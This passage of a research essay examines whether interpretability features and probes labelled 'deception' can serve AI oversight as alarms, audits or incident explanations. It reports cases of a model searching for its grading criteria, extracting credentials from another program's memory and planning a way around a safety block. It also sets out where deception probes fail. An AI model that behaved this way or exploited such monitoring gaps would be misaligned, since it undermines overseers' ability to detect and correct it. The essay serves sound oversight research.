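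Researchers also write some descriptions without example texts, so near-misses cannot bias them. One method calculates which output tokens the feature's direction promotes most and gives those tokens to the explainer. The resulting descriptions are usually worse at predicting what activates a feature, but they can suggest near-misses that nobody had considered. In one case, the activating texts were about competition in business and finance, while the feature promoted the concept of war. The researchers concluded from both that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Useful near-misses to test would therefore be business texts without competition and texts about actual wars.

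The list of foils published with a label should also include the method that found them and the scores for each family. Even brief notes can record conditions that a short label leaves out. In the collection that McCann re-examined, experts' notes on "plural nouns" features include several languages, predictions of "are" and "were", and doubts about whether a pattern was spurious. If the foils for "French text" are public, a reader can see that they are all English questions about money, add some French statements and run the test again.

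## Judging whether a label serves oversight

An overseer can use an accurate label to predict which texts activate a feature. Whether that helps depends on what the overseer has to decide. Overseers use labels to raise alarms while a model is running, to audit a model before release, and to explain incidents. A label that is good enough for one of these jobs can mislead them in another.

### The distinction behind each use

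An alarm has to distinguish deceiving someone from describing deception, and intending harm from discussing it. The Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026) describes how Anthropic handled this problem when monitoring the model's training. The company used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features for a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

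The monitoring found real problems, including a case where a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its grade. But the flagged transcripts needed filtering, which shows that the features alone did not separate problems from harmless behavior well enough to serve as an alarm. With this cut-off, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, whether or not anything is wrong. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the flagged transcripts it discarded, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

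Auditors want to know how a model will behave when nobody is testing it, so they need to distinguish a model that recognises it is being tested from one that is processing text about tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes experiments that suppress internal representations of evaluation awareness and measure the effect in honeypot scenarios, which are designed to elicit misbehaviour. If such a representation were also active on ordinary text about exams, a change in behaviour after suppressing it would be hard to interpret.

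Explaining an incident requires distinguishing what a model did from what it thought it was doing. In one case, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. In another case, the model planned a way around a safety block, and features for evasion and secrecy activated although its text mentioned neither. Natural-language summaries of its activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. An investigator who relied on a label like "policy violation" might wrongly report that the model broke the rules deliberately.

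### What deception probes detect

Most evidence on whether internal signals track such distinctions comes from probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations for examples they have sorted, such as honest and deceptive answers. Unlike an SAE feature's boundary, a probe's boundary depends on the contrast the researchers chose.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a widely used probe on true sentences, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected the code, the figure fell to 73.2%.

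Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this kind of probe on ten deception datasets for the model Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC, the probability of ranking a deceptive answer above an honest one, was 0.689. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suspect the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

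They then trained probes on 16 narrower contrasts, such as bluffing and concealment. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose the probes after seeing the results, which inflates the gain. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. In a separate test on invented scenarios, the probe made for a given type of deception beat the general probe in 12 of 16 cases. The choice of contrast matters, and no single contrast worked well on every dataset.

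von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what earlier probes were following. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones, but so would anything that recognised the character's instructions. To remove that clue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character instructions.

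In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. For example, the two possible answers to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instructions | True answer breaks format |
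|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes seem to have partly learned to recognise obedience, which usually accompanies honesty in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its lead on the character test is more informative. The third probe did well on the character test despite failing the formatting test, so obedience can't explain every result.

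*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why more data of the same kind would not fix this. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on contexts that call for true answers, the true answer is always the prescribed one, so a probe for one property is also a probe for the other. In a context that calls for a lie, the true answer is the one that isn't prescribed. The probe's AUROCs for the two properties therefore add up to exactly 1, and an AUROC of 0.3 for truth means an AUROC of 0.7 for the prescribed answer.

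A probe can produce perfect results by detecting something other than what its label describes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie followed a "Let's play a fiction game" prompt, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt template rather than dishonesty.

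A probe with a high AUROC may still be of little use as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the text and could not have detected an intention in the model that wrote it.

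### Features with "deception" labels

Studies of labelled features are fewer and smaller. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a party game in which lying about their secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. In Gemma, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the features expected to activate, labelled as secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

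Those labels may still be accurate. "Falsehoods in political speech" is a good label for a feature that fires on articles about political falsehoods, and such a feature wouldn't be expected to fire when a player falsely claims to be a Liberal. But an overseer who used it as a lie detector would get false alarms from news stories and miss lies like the player's.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, and none of these changes stopped the model from lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The contrast suggests that features for topics are easier to find than features for deceiving, though the researchers call their findings preliminary and some models played only two games.

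Using many SAE features together doesn't clearly help either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on the SAE features of Gemma 2 27B with probes on its ordinary activations. The SAE probes generally did about as well or slightly worse, but they improved some scores when the lies were responses to harmful requests, perhaps by separating deception from other safety-related signals.

No published study appears to have tested whether labels written with near-misses capture any of these distinctions. The probe results are a reason to run such a test, because they show that the choice of contrast changes what a detector responds to. However, a label written from the right contrast would still describe the same feature.

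### The trouble with honest test cases

Testing whether a deception label serves oversight requires examples that really are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough of them. Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything, just as a stick insect doesn't plan to fool a bird. One way to check for intent is to change what the listener knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

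Role-play causes a similar problem. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a dramatic scene in which the agent snaps to attention and gives his word. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. Instructions may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

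Whether role-play should count as deception also depends on the overseer. Von Klinski and colleagues count the false statements of a model playing a flat-earther as lies, because users see the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for writing it. The coding assistant's overseer, however, included requested role-play among the four foils that "deception" must exclude. A probe that flags every flat-earther would therefore meet von Klinski and colleagues' standard but give this overseer false alarms.

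Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build better cases. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. One of these models translated a user's sentence into French with feminine endings, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The tests also included questions on topics where the model had no hidden belief, such as the user's age. A false denial about gender and an honest one about age can have almost the same wording, which makes them good near-misses.

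Detectors that worked on lies produced by prompting did much worse here. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its drop in accuracy came from a threshold that didn't suit the new texts. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected for beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

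They conclude that current detectors may contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The same limit applies to labelled features. Auditors have a reason to read the transcript when a "deception" feature fires, but they learn very little when it doesn't.

### Safe and unsafe prompts in pairs

Harmful requests are easier to sort than lies, because people can judge a request without knowing what the model believes. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the XSTest benchmark has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill weeds in a garden, that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which its creators made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. A feature for harmful requests should fire on the unsafe version but not the safe one.

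*Safe Transformer* (2026) shows how badly an internal signal can do on such prompts. It gives a language model a "safety bit", a single internal value that determines whether the model refuses. The original model refused 42.0% of the unsafe prompts and answered 94.8% of the safe ones. The modified model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts, so a test with only those prompts would have made the bit look nearly perfect. But it answered only 80 of the 250 safe prompts (32%), so it can't have separated most of the pairs.

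Less demanding tests produce better results. In *SafeSwitch* (2025), probes predicted unsafe responses with an F1 score above 90%. They still mistook some safe requests for malicious ones and missed some harmful requests that users had hidden among harmless ones.

XSTest checks whether a signal follows the meaning of a request or only its vocabulary. It doesn't measure what the model intends to do. An overseer who cares about intent needs pairs where the request stays the same but the model's action differs, such as one transcript where an assistant deletes a user's backups and another where it warns against deleting them.

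### When the effect matters more than the trigger

Near-misses help describe what activates a feature, but that may be the wrong thing to describe. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that automatic labels are based entirely on activations, regardless of how a feature influences the model. They adopt a stricter standard from the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept only if that part activates on instances of the concept and changing the part alters the concept's role in the output.

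The feature for unsafe and risky code in Mythos Preview shows why the second condition matters. When Anthropic amplified the feature in the credentials case, the model searched for credentials less and often refused to continue, calling the task unsafe, although one might expect from the label that it would take more risks. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, because the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anyone who claims that the feature caused the search would need to account for both results.

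Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how well different labels describe a feature's effects. They amplified the feature while the model continued short openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A language model received the label and the three sets of texts, and was asked to pick the set that matched the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

Labels based on a feature's effects did better on this test than labels based on activating texts, often by a wide margin. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that a feature's direction promotes, and also the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature. Combining this evidence with activating texts usually gave the best results, on this test and at predicting what activates a feature. For Gemma 2, combined labels did 6–10% better than the best single method.

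They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the effect-based label was a broader version of the other. The remaining 13 had no clear connection between their labels. All 100 features had labels that passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

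Effect-based labels can also uncover features that an auditor would miss when searching a database of activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no known activating text and used their output tokens to construct inputs for them. These inputs activated 62% of the features that read the model's main internal state and 9% of those that read its MLP layers, one of the model's processing stages.

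Whether oversight needs evidence of a feature's effects depends on how the label is used. An alarm can work with a feature that has no effect on the output, as long as the feature fires at the right times. Explaining an incident, or planning to prevent one by suppressing a feature, requires evidence of how the feature affects the output.

### If the label is right and the feature is wrong

Suppose testing with near-misses has led to an accurate label, "lying, whether real, fictional, reported or acted", but the overseer wanted an alarm for real lies. The easiest response is to narrow the claim and use the feature only to collect transcripts about lying for people to read. This requires no new research, but the overseer still has no alarm.

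Another option is to combine features. Suppose this feature fires on 90% of the assistant's lies and 90% of its reports of other people's lies. A second feature, for statements about the assistant's own work, fires on 90% of the lies and 5% of the reports. If the two fire independently within each group, requiring both catches 81% of the lies and 4.5% of the reports. Each added condition removes false alarms but misses some lies. Combining features also requires a suitable second feature, and Ronge and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish features with similar themes.

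A third response is to train a probe on the contrast that the feature ignores. Near-misses are more powerful here than in labelling, because adding them to a probe's training data moves the boundary itself. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe differs from the true-and-false-statement probe in the table mainly by including questions with orders to answer falsely, and it did much better when obeying conflicted with telling the truth. However, someone has to supply correctly sorted examples, which is difficult for the reasons Smith and colleagues describe. Each new cue may also need its own contrast. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 with the characters.

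The overseer can also start from the concept and search for a feature that fits it. The developers of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, did this because nobody can label a feature by looking at strings of genetic letters. To find features for regions that code for proteins, one averages every feature's activation over the coding positions and again over the non-coding positions, then subtracts:

d = mean(f | coding) − mean(f | non-coding).

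Here f is the list of the SAE's 32,768 feature activations at one position, and the few largest entries of d identify the candidates. If all the DNA came from one bacterium, a feature for bacterial DNA would be high in both averages, and the subtraction would mostly cancel it out. The developers also scored the candidates against known coding regions.

The search cancels only what both groups share, so differences in wording can remain. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied a similar comparison to 3,573 pairs of responses from a model trained to hide an objective. One response in each pair concealed the objective and the other admitted it. Two of the most prominent features fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and on praise for the user's question. When the original model, which had no objective to hide, processed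 the same responses, the praise feature still showed half the difference. At least that half must come from the wording of the responses. The supposed reasoning features that Ma's team examined had the same weakness.

A concept-first search lets the overseer define the concept before seeing any features, and it takes much less work than labelling every feature. The overseer still needs to test the candidate features on near-misses, to check that they respond to the concept and not to a cue that often accompanies it. There may also be no feature that fits, in which case a probe is the better choice if the overseer can supply good examples.

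### An acceptance check for "deception"

An overseer can turn these considerations into a test with a fixed rule. Suppose the coding assistant's overseer wants an alarm, and the proposed label is "the assistant tells its user something it knows to be false, and means the user to believe it". The overseer collects 200 real lies, 200 texts for each of the four foils, and 200 for a fifth family that the explainer never saw, in which the assistant tells the truth against instructions. The overseer also collects 10,000 ordinary messages, because even with a low false-alarm rate on these, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. The texts in each family should come from many templates, or the result may depend on a single phrase, as in *Rift*.

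The overseer sets the activation threshold and writes down the rule before running any of the texts:

- Reject the feature as an alarm if it fires on fewer than 160 of the 200 lies, on more than 4 texts in any foil family, or on more than 10 ordinary messages.
- Reject the label's wording if the scorer, using the label, disagrees with the feature on more than 30 texts in any family of 200.

The limit of 4 is strict. A feature that fires on 5% of a foil family would pass that family only about 3% of the time. However, a good feature may also fail by chance. One that fires on 1% of every foil family would have about a 23% chance of exceeding the limit in at least one of the five. Larger families would reduce this risk. All the counts below are invented.

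| Family | Texts | Feature fires | Allowed | Scorer and feature disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to the user | 200 | 172 | At least 160 | 28 |
| Fiction about liars | 200 | 3 | At most 4 | 3 |
| Reports of someone else's lie | 200 | 2 | At most 4 | 2 |
| Honest mistakes | 200 | 4 | At most 4 | 9 |
| Requested role-play | 200 | 188 | At most 4 | 186 |
| Truth against instructions | 200 | 1 | At most 4 | 1 |
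| Ordinary messages | 10,000 | 6 | At most 10 | 9 |

Role-play fails both parts of the rule. Pooling the foils would have hidden this failure, because the feature does not fire on 802 of the 1,000 foil texts and fires on 86% of the lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 83%.

The explainer can change the label to "the assistant tells its user something it knows to be false, in earnest or in role-play", which might reduce the disagreements in the role-play family to 12. The label would then pass, but the feature would still fire on 188 role-play texts, so the overseer should reject the feature as an alarm.

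Adding a second feature might fix the alarm. Suppose a feature for requests to play a character fires on 186 of those 188 texts and on 6 of the 172 lies that the first feature caught. An alarm that sounds only when the first feature fires and the second does not would catch 166 lies and flag 2 role-play texts, which is within the limits. The combination has to pass again on new texts, because the overseer chose the second feature after seeing the failures. It would also miss any lie told during a role-play. The new test should therefore include conversations in which the assistant plays a character as requested and also lies about the real test results, and it should require the alarm to catch at least 160 of 200 such lies.
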